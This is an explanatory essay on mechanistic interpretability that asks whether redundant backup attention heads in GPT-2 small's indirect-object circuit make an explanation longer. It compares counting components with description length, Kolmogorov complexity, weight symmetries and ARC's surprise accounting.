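# Do redundant copies of a mechanism make the explanation of a neural network longer?

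## Backup heads and the problem of counting them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. It aims to explain which parts do what, in an account short enough for a person to use and accurate enough to match what the network does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) names two assumptions on which the field rests: that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behavior, and that a sparse subset of the network runs that algorithm.

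Language models often contain several parts that do the same job. Some of these parts contribute little in normal operation but much more when a researcher disables others. Whether such duplicates make the explanation longer depends on what one counts. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and is compact enough to describe in some detail.

### Heads, circuits and ablation

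GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

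Every position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in this model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. The stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far, and the model computes the logits from its final value. A part of the model can therefore affect the prediction directly, by adding something that raises a token's logit, or indirectly, by adding something that later parts use as input.

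An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. One set of a head's weights determines which positions it copies from, or "attends to", and another determines what information it takes from them and writes at the current position. MLP layers, which are made of neurons, sit between the attention layers and transform the vector at each position without moving information between positions. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

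A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behavior. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and a circuit as a subgraph.

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. The crudest version sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant, which is perhaps why Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same grammatical form containing three unrelated names. This preserves information about the grammar while removing information about which name occurs twice.

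### The indirect object circuit

That information matters because of the task Wang and colleagues chose, indirect object identification (IOI). In a typical sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

The model's score was its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

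A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went" |
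| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Give the same signal by another route, through the information stored at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last word, "to", pass the signal on, which steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
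| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take on the name movers' role once those are gone |

The name movers matter most here. The researchers found them by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. One head at a time, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution from a sentence with three random names, holding the other heads fixed. Swapping heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops in the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test copying separately, the researchers passed names through the weights that determine what a head writes. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

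When Wang and colleagues ablated all the attention heads outside the circuit, the 26 heads in it still gave 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left the MLP layers running throughout, which matters because knocking out the first of those layers reverses the sign of the logit difference.

### How the backup heads came to light

Each class in the circuit contained several similar heads, so the researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, even though the residual stream is a sum and removing the largest contributions to "Mary" should have eliminated a large part of that difference.

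Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had contributed slightly before the knockout were now the main contributors. S-inhibition heads also appeared among the contributors, so the researchers excluded every head that already belonged to another class, kept those whose effect exceeded 2%, and named the resulting eight heads backup name movers. They call this selection arbitrary but say that the exact choice of heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves. The eight heads do not account for the whole recovery, because the negative name movers also lowered the correct name's logit by less after the knockout, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

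Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot take over by changing their own output. They sit in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and heads in one layer run in parallel, so ablating a name mover can only change how later layers use what 9.0 and 9.7 write. The other six are in layers 10 and 11 and can respond to at least part of what is missing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) proposes a mechanism, based on the model's weights, in which the name movers' outputs keep backup heads from attending to the indirect object and ablation removes that block.

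The term "backup head" now covers any attention head that matters little in the intact model but more once other heads are gone. Self-repair is the partial recovery of a behavior after ablation because later components change what they do. Later work has found the same pattern. On this task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a change of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the pattern on general text in several model families.

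Wang and colleagues hypothesized, but did not test, that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so favors networks that work with parts missing. They also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules. Two heads may look interchangeable on one narrow kind of sentence but differ on the rest of the training text. Even on IOI sentences, only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble the name movers.

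### Two measures of length

One way to measure the length of an explanation is to count the heads, neurons or other components it lists, whether or not they resemble one another. By this measure, the explanation of the IOI circuit has length 26. The step that copies the name to the output has length 11, because it includes three name movers and eight backups.

Another answer is its description length, the number of bits it takes to state something in a fixed code. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) count both the bits that state an explanation and the bits that correct it wherever it departs from the model. A short explanation that gets a lot wrong therefore saves fewer bits than it seems to.

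The length of an explanation depends on the code it is written in, but there is a limit to how much a clever choice of code can shorten it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) restates the standard result that switching from one universal computer to another changes the length of the shortest program for a function by at most a constant, whatever the function. That constant is negligible for an entire large model, but it may not be for something as small as the job of one attention head.

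On the eleven name-copying heads the two measures can come far apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it takes 1,000 bits to state what a name mover does. Call the few bits that say "the same mechanism again, at this place" a pointer. A pointer has to single out one head among 144, which takes 8 bits, since 7 bits distinguish only 128. If all eleven heads are exact copies, meaning that they compute the same function, the description costs

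$$1{,}000 + 11 \times 8 = 1{,}088 \text{ bits.}$$

Writing out the mechanism separately for every head would take 11,088 bits. There are eleven components either way, but perhaps only one mechanism. Near copies fall between one mechanism and eleven, because they compute the same function with differences that one must describe separately. If each of the ten heads after the first needed 100 bits of corrections, the total would be 2,088 bits.

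The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. An MLP layer of GPT-2 small is one component if one counts layers, but it contains 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. An explanation that lists "the first MLP layer" as one item has a low component count, even though explaining what that layer does may require a very long description.

The number of heads in a circuit depends on the criterion for including one, so a count means little unless the criterion is known. Wang and colleagues counted 26. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) puts the circuit for the same task in the same model at roughly 15. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads, at the last token position, that suffices to control the answer when their outputs come from a different input. It finds three, all of them S-inhibition heads, so the set includes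 no name movers or backups. A stricter threshold for "suffices" raises the number to four.

Wang and colleagues also give a simpler, imaginary case. A model runs two identical circuits in parallel, with no shared parts, and produces the right output if either of them does. One circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behavior, but the researchers want an explanation to include both because the model uses both. Few would disagree that a full account should mention the duplicate, though how much length this adds is an open question. The explanation might have to describe the entire circuit again, or only note that there are two.

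### What hangs on the count

Irreducible complexity here means the claim that a network has no faithful explanation much shorter than the network itself. The intuition behind it, given in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), is that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes and it seems unlikely that anyone could distill its behavior into a paragraph.

Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some input. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further, claiming that the valuable part of a language model is the part that resists explanation.

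All such claims compare two lengths, and how redundancy affects the comparison depends on how copies are counted. Suppose a network contains ten copies of every mechanism. If each copy adds its full length to the explanation, the explanation grows in proportion to the network. If each copy after the first adds only a pointer, the explanation could be close to a tenth of that length, and backup heads would be evidence that the network contains repetition a good explanation can leave out. Two people could therefore agree on every experimental result about GPT-2 small and still disagree about whether its backup heads make it harder to explain, because they count copies differently.

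There are at least four ways to do the counting:

- Count a copied mechanism once, and pay a pointer for each further place where it occurs. The formula for description length in Gauderis and colleagues has this shape, with one term for each distinct component and a separate term for the wiring that connects them.
- Count every component. Eleven heads are then eleven items, however alike they are.
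- Count only what each input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights into many small pieces, chosen so that as few as possible are necessary on any one input. On this approach a part that is idle on a given sentence adds nothing to the explanation of that sentence.
- Measure how tightly the parameters are fixed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tie description length to the learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It is low when many different settings of the parameters would do the job equally well, and no one has to list components to define it.

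## The case for counting a copied mechanism once

If someone already understood head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, and head 10.0 did exactly the same thing, a second full account would teach them almost nothing. They would only need a pointer telling them that head 10.0 exists and where it is. The case for counting a copied mechanism once generalizes this example, and a branch of computer science has already worked out most of the theory it needs.

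### Kolmogorov complexity and the two-part code

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object $x$ by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a row of 10,000 ones in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). Writing it out takes 10,000 bits, but a program that prints "1" in a loop needs little beyond the number 10,000, which fits in 14 bits. The digits of π also have a short program. But fewer than one in a thousand strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

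Functions also have a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes the function to a given precision. This version is the relevant one for attention heads because a head is a function of its input vectors.

The conditional version, $K(y \mid x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x$ as input, without counting the length of $x$. If $y$ equals $x$, the program only has to print its input, which takes a few bits. If the two share no information, $K(y \mid x)$ is about as large as $K(y)$.

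Nobody can use $K$ directly on real data, for reasons that come up below. In practice people use the minimum description length principle, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity. Its simplest form is the two-part code. A sender transmits a model, then transmits the data in a code that exploits the model, and chooses the model that makes the total shortest:

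$$L = \min_\theta \left\{ L(\theta) - \log_2 Q_\theta(\text{data}) \right\}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model $\theta$, and $Q_\theta(\text{data})$ is the probability that the model gives to the data. Data take fewer bits to encode when the model gives them a higher probability. A more elaborate model shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the data than it adds to $L(\theta)$.

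Grünwald and Vitányi explain that $K(x)$ is, up to a constant, the length of the best two-part code for $x$. The first part describes the regular aspects of $x$ and the second describes the irregular ones. In their example of astronomical observations, the first part contains the laws of gravity and the second contains the measurement errors. For a group of similar heads, the obvious split is to state the shared mechanism once and then list how each head departs from it.

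### What copies add

Let $x$ be the full description of one head, and take a list of $n$ exact copies of it. One program for the list consists of the shortest program for $x$, the shortest program for the number $n$, and a loop that prints $x$ that many times. The loop has a fixed length $c$, whatever the head and however many copies there are, so

$$K(\underbrace{x, x, \dots, x}_{n}) \le K(x) + K(n) + c.$$

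The list can't be much simpler than $x$ either, since its first entry is $x$. Together, all the copies after the first therefore add at most $K(n) + c$ bits. $K(n)$ grows very slowly. In the standard code for whole numbers that Grünwald and Vitányi set out, 11 takes 8 bits, 1,000 takes 16 and a million takes 28.

Near copies need the conditional version. Péter Gács proved in 1974 that for any two objects, up to a constant,

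$$K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y \mid x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest program for $x$. Once someone has described $x$ as briefly as possible, $y$ adds only what $x$ leaves open. An exact copy adds a constant, an unrelated head adds its full length, and a near copy adds the length of its corrections. The equation also holds with $x$ and $y$ swapped. That is convenient for backup heads, because nobody has to decide whether the name mover or the backup is the original.

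The number $n$ specifies how many copies there are but not their locations, which matter in a network, so each copy also needs its 8-bit pointer. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the general rule behind that figure, which is that picking one item from a list of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits if every item gets an equally long code.

### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

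The three name movers and eight backups are a convenient test case. The following calculation is an illustration based only on the model's dimensions, and it assumes without experimental evidence that the heads are similar.

An attention head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices (query, key, value and output), each with 768 × 64 entries. Leaving out the small bias terms, that makes

$$4 \times 768 \times 64 = 196{,}608 \text{ weights,}$$

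or 1,572,864 bits at 8 bits per weight. If the first head is written out where it stands, exact copies need ten pointers.

| If the eleven heads are | the description contains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Eleven heads in full | 17,301,504 |
| Exact copies | One head and ten pointers | 1,572,944 |
| Near copies, each 10% different | One head, ten pointers and ten sets of corrections | 3,145,808 |

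Adding ten exact copies of a head lengthens its 1.57-million-bit description by 80 bits. If each copy needs a correction 10% as long as the original description, the total doubles, but it is still less than a fifth as long as separate descriptions of all eleven heads.

More generally, if each of the ten copies differs from the first head by a fraction $d$, the explanation takes about $1 + 10d$ heads' worth of bits, compared with eleven if every head is listed separately. At $d = 0.45$ the explanation is half as long as the separate listing, and at $d = 0.9$ it is still ten heads long. Imperfect copies therefore weaken the case for counting once gradually. The value of $d$ for real backup heads has to be measured.

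The number of bits per weight is an arbitrary choice, and Yang and colleagues note that it affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. At 16 bits per weight, every head in the table doubles in length while the pointers stay at 8 bits, so the ratios hardly change. The figure of 1.57 million bits is also only an upper bound on the complexity of a head. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) cites a line of work on compression in which networks turned out to be much simpler than their parameter counts suggest.

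Counting these eleven heads as one also shortens the whole model by only about 1.6%, at 8 bits for each of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters. The choice of counting method would matter to the total length only if there were much more copying.

### Equal heads can have different weights

A program that compared heads weight by weight could easily miss an exact copy, because different weights can produce the same attention scores. To decide where to attend, a head multiplies the vector at the current position by the query matrix $W_Q$, which gives 64 numbers, and the vector at another position by the key matrix $W_K$, which gives 64 more. The attention score is the dot product of the two lists. The weights affect this score only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. In a head with one internal dimension instead of 64, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 2 would give the same scores as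 a 3 and a 4, because both pairs multiply to 12.

With 64 dimensions there is much more freedom. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replace $W_Q$ with $M^{-\top} W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ with $M W_K$. Then

$$(M^{-\top} W_Q)^\top (M W_K) = W_Q^\top M^{-1} M W_K = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

A change of internal basis like this can alter every weight in the query and key matrices while leaving every attention score the same. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way, because only their product $W_O W_V$ affects what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues call the query-key product the head's QK circuit and the value-output product its OV circuit. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the two circuits as the head's canonical representation because together they determine its behavior. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) applies the same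 idea to a whole model. It treats a model as unchanged by new weights if the predicted probabilities stay the same for every possible input, even if intermediate values differ.

A code for copied heads therefore has to describe the products. If it describes raw weights, two heads with identical behavior can look unrelated, and the second takes another 1.57 million bits. A code for raw weights could instead state the two matrices that convert one head's basis into the other's. These have 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 entries, which take 65,536 bits at 8 bits each, ignoring rounding. That is about 4% of the bits for a head, and all of them describe differences that have no effect.

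Counting the weights that training cannot determine gives the same 4%. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) finds that $1/(2H)$ of attention weights have no effect of their own, where $H$ is the number of heads in a layer. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, so the share is 1/24, or 8,192 of a head's 196,608 weights.

Stating the factors of the two products in an agreed standard basis takes fewer bits than writing the products out in full. Each product is a 768 × 768 matrix, and together they have six times as many entries as the head has weights. One can, for example, choose $M$ so that a 64 × 64 block of the key matrix becomes the identity matrix, which then takes no bits to describe. Doing this for both products reduces the description of a head to 188,416 numbers, or about 1.51 million bits.

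Many newer models have less freedom of this kind because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) works out that the 64 dimensions fall into 32 planes, and that only a rotation and a rescaling within each plane keep every attention score unchanged. The query-key side therefore has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom.

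The order of the heads within a layer doesn't matter either, because the model adds up their outputs, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains. So a pointer could specify only the layer, which takes 4 bits when there are 12 layers.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also describes a symmetry that matters for counting mechanisms. Suppose two heads replace one. Both attend exactly as the original did, but one writes 30% of the original output and the other writes 70%. Their outputs add up to the original on every input, so the network behaves the same. Describing the extra head takes only a pointer and one number for the split, perhaps 16 bits in all, but it adds as much to a count of components as any other head. This is probably the best argument for counting a mechanism once, because splitting a head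 changes the number of parts without changing what has to be explained.

### Boxes and wires

Kolmogorov complexity applies to anything one can write down as a string. Gauderis and colleagues define a length specifically for explanations of networks. They draw the model as a string diagram, in which boxes stand for processing steps and wires stand for what passes between them. Their compositional description length has three terms:

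$$L = \underbrace{L(D)}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\sum_{f} L(f)}_{\text{distinct boxes}} + \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}}_{\text{human meaning}}$$

$L(D)$ is the length of the diagram $D$, which records which box goes where. The sum gives the length of the boxes' contents, and the last term is the length of the explanation that relates those contents to concepts a person already has. The sum runs over the distinct boxes in the diagram, so a box that occurs in five places adds its contents once, though its wiring is counted five times in $L(D)$. The last term also counts each distinct box once, because a reader has to learn what it means only once.

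Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the first two terms with a tiny classifier with 64 input features that outputs scores for two animals and two colors. They allow 8 bits for each parameter and 16 for each box or wire. Describing the classifier as a single dense box with a wire on each side takes 2,096 bits. A version with three boxes takes 1,824, but its color box depends partly on information it shares with the animal pathway. Separating the two pathways reduces the total to 1,744 bits, with 144 for nine boxes and wires and 1,600 for 200 parameters.

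Their example has no repeated box, but it is easy to add one. The color box has 2 × 32 = 64 parameters, which take 512 bits. A second copy that reads the same features needs one more box, one more wire in and one more wire out:

$$1{,}744 + 3 \times 16 = 1{,}792 \text{ bits.}$$

If the contents had to be stated again, the total would be 2,304. The copy adds 48 bits instead of 560.

If a researcher draws two identical boxes under different names, the explanation's total length includes both until someone notices and redraws the diagram with one. Gauderis and colleagues use the term "compressive refinement" for a redrawing that keeps the model's behavior and shortens the explanation. Merging duplicate boxes is about the simplest example.

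Near copies save fewer bits under this formula than under Kolmogorov complexity. A color box that differs from the original in a single weight counts as a different box, so its contents add the full 512 bits. A researcher can recover most of the saving by redrawing the near copy as the original box plus a small correction. Suppose the two boxes differ only in how they treat three of the 32 features. The new drawing needs a repeat of the original box, a correction box with six parameters, and a box that adds their outputs. With the wires, that makes eight elements and six parameters, or 176 bits instead of 560.

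Allowing some error also shortens the description of near copies, but this method deserves more suspicion. Gauderis and colleagues let the user of an explanation set a tolerance for how far it may depart from each component. If two heads both fall within the tolerance of one box, that box can stand for both, and no corrections are needed. This is reasonable if the differences don't matter for the user's purpose. But a loose enough tolerance makes any two heads count as copies, so a count made this way means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

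### Rotated copies in a vision network

The most extensive practical use of this way of counting comes from image models. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found that many of its neurons are transformed versions of one another. For example, ten neurons detect curves, each in a different orientation. The researchers call this equivariance, meaning roughly that rotating the image has the same effect as switching from one neuron to another. One can check that the ten belong together by rotating an image that activates one of them and seeing whether the others respond in turn.

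In other families, the members differ in scale, color or left-right direction. Some families consist of detectors for dogs' heads with longer or shorter snouts. This variation is hardly a symmetry in the mathematical sense, but grouping the detectors still shortens the description.

The connections repeat too. Curve detectors in one layer excite detectors in a later layer that have the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one. Olah and colleagues show this for four orientations in each layer, which gives 16 sets of weights between the two layers. Apart from rotation, each set depends only on the angle between its two detectors, and there are only four such angles. A description can therefore state four patterns and explain how to rotate them. If all ten orientations followed the same rule, ten patterns would describe 100 sets of weights.

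Rotated copies are only near copies, because each responds to different images, but their corrections are very short. Given one curve detector, describing another requires only its angle, and picking one of ten angles takes 4 bits.

Olah and colleagues compare a family of this kind to a function that a compiler has pasted into a program everywhere it is used. A programmer reading the compiled code sees many blocks of instructions but needs to understand the function only once.

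Their other comparison is even more persuasive. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors at every position in the image. A network without convolution can compute the same thing, but it needs a separate set of neurons and weights for each position. Olah and colleagues say the convolutional network needs one neuron per feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. Hardly anyone would say that an explanation of the convolutional network has to describe its curve detector again for each position, so it is hard to see why the other network should need a longer explanation just because it stores the copies separately.

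The researchers might have seen families only because they were looking for them. To test this, they trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated versions. They had not tuned it and its accuracy was terrible. But it developed close relatives of several families from the original network, including the curve detectors and detectors for boundaries and fur, which is decent evidence that the families are real.

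Later theory also supports this. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a whole network responds to a symmetry in this regular way, some choice of weights gives the same function with the symmetry present in every layer. The proof assumes that the network's function determines its parameters in a suitable sense. It shows only that such weights exist, and training may have found different ones.

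In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on synthetic images with known symmetries. Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into simpler features. Erdogan and Lucic found that a single matrix could explain how the activations change when the image is transformed.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the families took a lot of close study of neurons. They also note that some families lack a member one would expect, and that a neuron may have slightly different wiring or a small exception, which someone who has studied only the template would miss. In a description-length calculation, these exceptions count as corrections.

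### Surprise accounting

A similar-looking proposal treats repetition differently. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to explain the behavior of networks with something looser than a mathematical proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to score an explanation by adding two quantities, both in bits. The first is how many things about the network had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold. The second is how surprising the behavior remains given the explanation.

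ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, these outputs amount to 256 bits of surprise, one for each combination. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, brings the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is a negated copy of the top half, so the last gate computes "something or its opposite", which is always true. This explanation leaves no surprise and takes 23 bits: 1 for the last gate, 7 for the matching pairs of gates, and 15 for the matching pairs of inputs, each of which may or may not have a NOT.

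A description-length account of the same circuit gives almost the same total as surprise accounting. If the layout is known, specifying the top half takes 7 bits for its gates and 15 for its possible NOTs, and the last gate takes 1 more. A short fixed instruction then produces the bottom half. Nearly all of these bits specify the contents of the top half, and very few are needed for the match between the halves. Surprise accounting needs no bits for the contents, because anyone can inspect the circuit, and uses them for the match instead.

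The difference would show with more copies. Suppose the circuit had a third half-sized block that also matched the top half. In a description, it would add a pointer and a brief instruction. In surprise accounting, it would add another 22 bits if the explanation relied on the match, and nothing if it didn't. So noticing repetition does lower the total under ARC's method, from 107 bits to 23, but the method does not support the rule that further copies add almost nothing.

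How surprising a match is also depends on what one expects in advance. In its figures, ARC assumes that the gates of the two halves could have been anything, independently of each other. That is a strange assumption for two heads that the same training process shaped on the same text. ARC expects that surprise accounting for real networks will have to run alongside training to account for how the model was optimized, and this could make similar heads much less surprising. The post does not include a worked example of this.

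### Objections to counting in bits

An obvious objection is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of every number. Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to find and print the first number with a complexity of at least $m$. The second program needs only a fixed number of bits plus the bits to state $m$, and for large $m$ this total is far less than $m$. A program shorter than $m$ bits would then print a number whose shortest program has at least $m$ bits, which is a contradiction.

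Showing that ten extra heads add little to an explanation requires only a short description that includes them, and any working code provides one. There is no general way to show that no shorter description exists. For example, the 10% corrections in the calculation above might follow from a simple rule that no one has noticed yet. Because a better description can only lower the estimate, a low estimate is better evidence than a high one.

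Practical substitutes for $K$ can miss copies that $K$ itself would account for. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest approximating $K$ with an ordinary compression program such as gzip. But gzip looks for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, and one head of GPT-2 small takes up 192 kilobytes at 8 bits per weight. If the heads were stored one after another, gzip would miss even an exact copy. A compressor with a longer memory would find that copy but would still miss one in a different internal basis. So if such a program finds no repetition across heads, that doesn't show that the heads have nothing in common.

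Another objection is that the length depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a compiler between them, so stating the exact complexity of one particular object is not very meaningful. Shaw and colleagues prove that some description-length measures for transformers come within a constant of the best possible as the models' resources grow, but they similarly warn that the constant may matter because real models and datasets are finite.

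A compiler may well take tens of thousands of bits, so the figure of 80 bits for ten pointers describes one convenient code and is meaningless as a statement about Kolmogorov complexity. For the eleven heads, the gap between 1.57 million and 17.3 million bits is far too large for a compiler of that size to close. If each name mover took only 1,000 bits, a compiler could close the gap, so anyone making the comparison should choose a code before counting.

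The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a description with few bits can still be hard to understand. Someone who has a short program for π must still run it to learn the ten-thousandth digit. Gauderis and colleagues accept the general point, which is why their formula has a separate term for human meaning. They also note that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person.

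With exact copies, "head 10.0 does what head 9.9 does" is both shorter and easier to read than a second full account. With near copies, brevity and readability can conflict. The shortest way to get from one head to another might be a formula that adjusts thousands of weights at once. Counting in bits would favor that formula, even though a reader might learn more from two plain descriptions that overlap.

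Gauderis and colleagues also warn that a large diagram can be too hard to understand even if each box in it is simple, because the reader still has to work out how the boxes combine. For example, a pointer gives a backup head's location but not the reason it stays inactive until the name movers are removed. That reason lies in the connections between the heads, and describing them takes more than the pointer's 8 bits, even if the backup is a perfect copy.

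## The case for counting every component

Anyone who wants to stop GPT-2 small from copying names has to switch off eleven heads. Knowing that several of them do the same job helps, but it doesn't reduce that number. The case for counting every component starts from tasks like this one. It treats an explanation as a list of the parts that can produce a behavior, along with what each part causes, so every such part makes the explanation longer.

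Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a definition that fits this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities inside the model and trace a step-by-step causal chain from input to output. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate activations. An account of name copying that mentions only head 9.9 might predict the right word every time, but it would be wrong about layers 10 and 11, where other heads also write the name.

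Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that understanding and compression are closely related, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original without obviously being easier to understand. They regard good explanations as a special kind of compression, so this point doesn't commit them to counting every component.

### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for deciding which parts belong in a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ is ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of heads $K$ removed.

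- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K \subseteq C$. The circuit and the model also respond alike when they lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head $v$ in $C$ there is some set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head makes a difference in at least one situation.

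Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which $K$ is empty, and it doesn't require any backup heads. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. These 13 heads were about as faithful as all 26 in the full circuit.

The completeness test requires the circuit to include the backups. If $K$ contains the three name movers, removing $K$ leaves the full model with 95% of its logit difference, but it leaves the 13-head circuit without the heads that copy the name to the output. The results for the model and the circuit will differ until the circuit includes whatever components took over in the model.

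The backups pass the minimality test only because the researcher can choose $K$. Removing one backup from an intact circuit changes little, so Wang and colleagues removed the name movers first and then most of the backups one after another. Removing head 11.2 changed the logit difference by 0.42, or 12% of the full model's score. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, which they tested with the negative name movers also removed, the change was only 0.04, or about 1%. With a 2% threshold for a "large" change, the circuit would have lost two of its eight backups.

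The formula also takes an absolute value, so a head can pass even when removing it improves performance. Head 9.6 is one of the three main name movers, but removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Completeness is much harder to check than the other two criteria because a circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each whole class of heads, and sets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the mismatch. The random sets and the classes gave small mismatches. The greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's score, using odd mixtures such as two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search. So the 26 heads fail the test that justified including the backups, and a list that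 passed it would probably be longer.

### The simplest redundant system

The logic is easier to see in a system with two parts. Suppose that $P$ (the primary) and $B$ (the backup) are exact copies, that each outputs TRUE when some condition holds, and that

$$\text{output} = P \text{ or } B.$$

An ablated part outputs FALSE. Let $F$ be the share of correct answers on inputs where the condition holds. Then $F$ is 1 if at least one part is present and 0 if both are ablated, so each part is sufficient for the right output but not necessary.

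A researcher who ablates one part at a time from the intact system will therefore find neither, because the output never changes. The circuit $\{P\}$ is faithful on its own, but it is incomplete. Removing $K = \{P\}$ from both the circuit and the system leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the system still contains $B$ and scores 1. Only $\{P, B\}$ is complete. It is also minimal, because removing $P$ after $B$ lowers the score from 1 to 0, as does removing $B$ after $P$.

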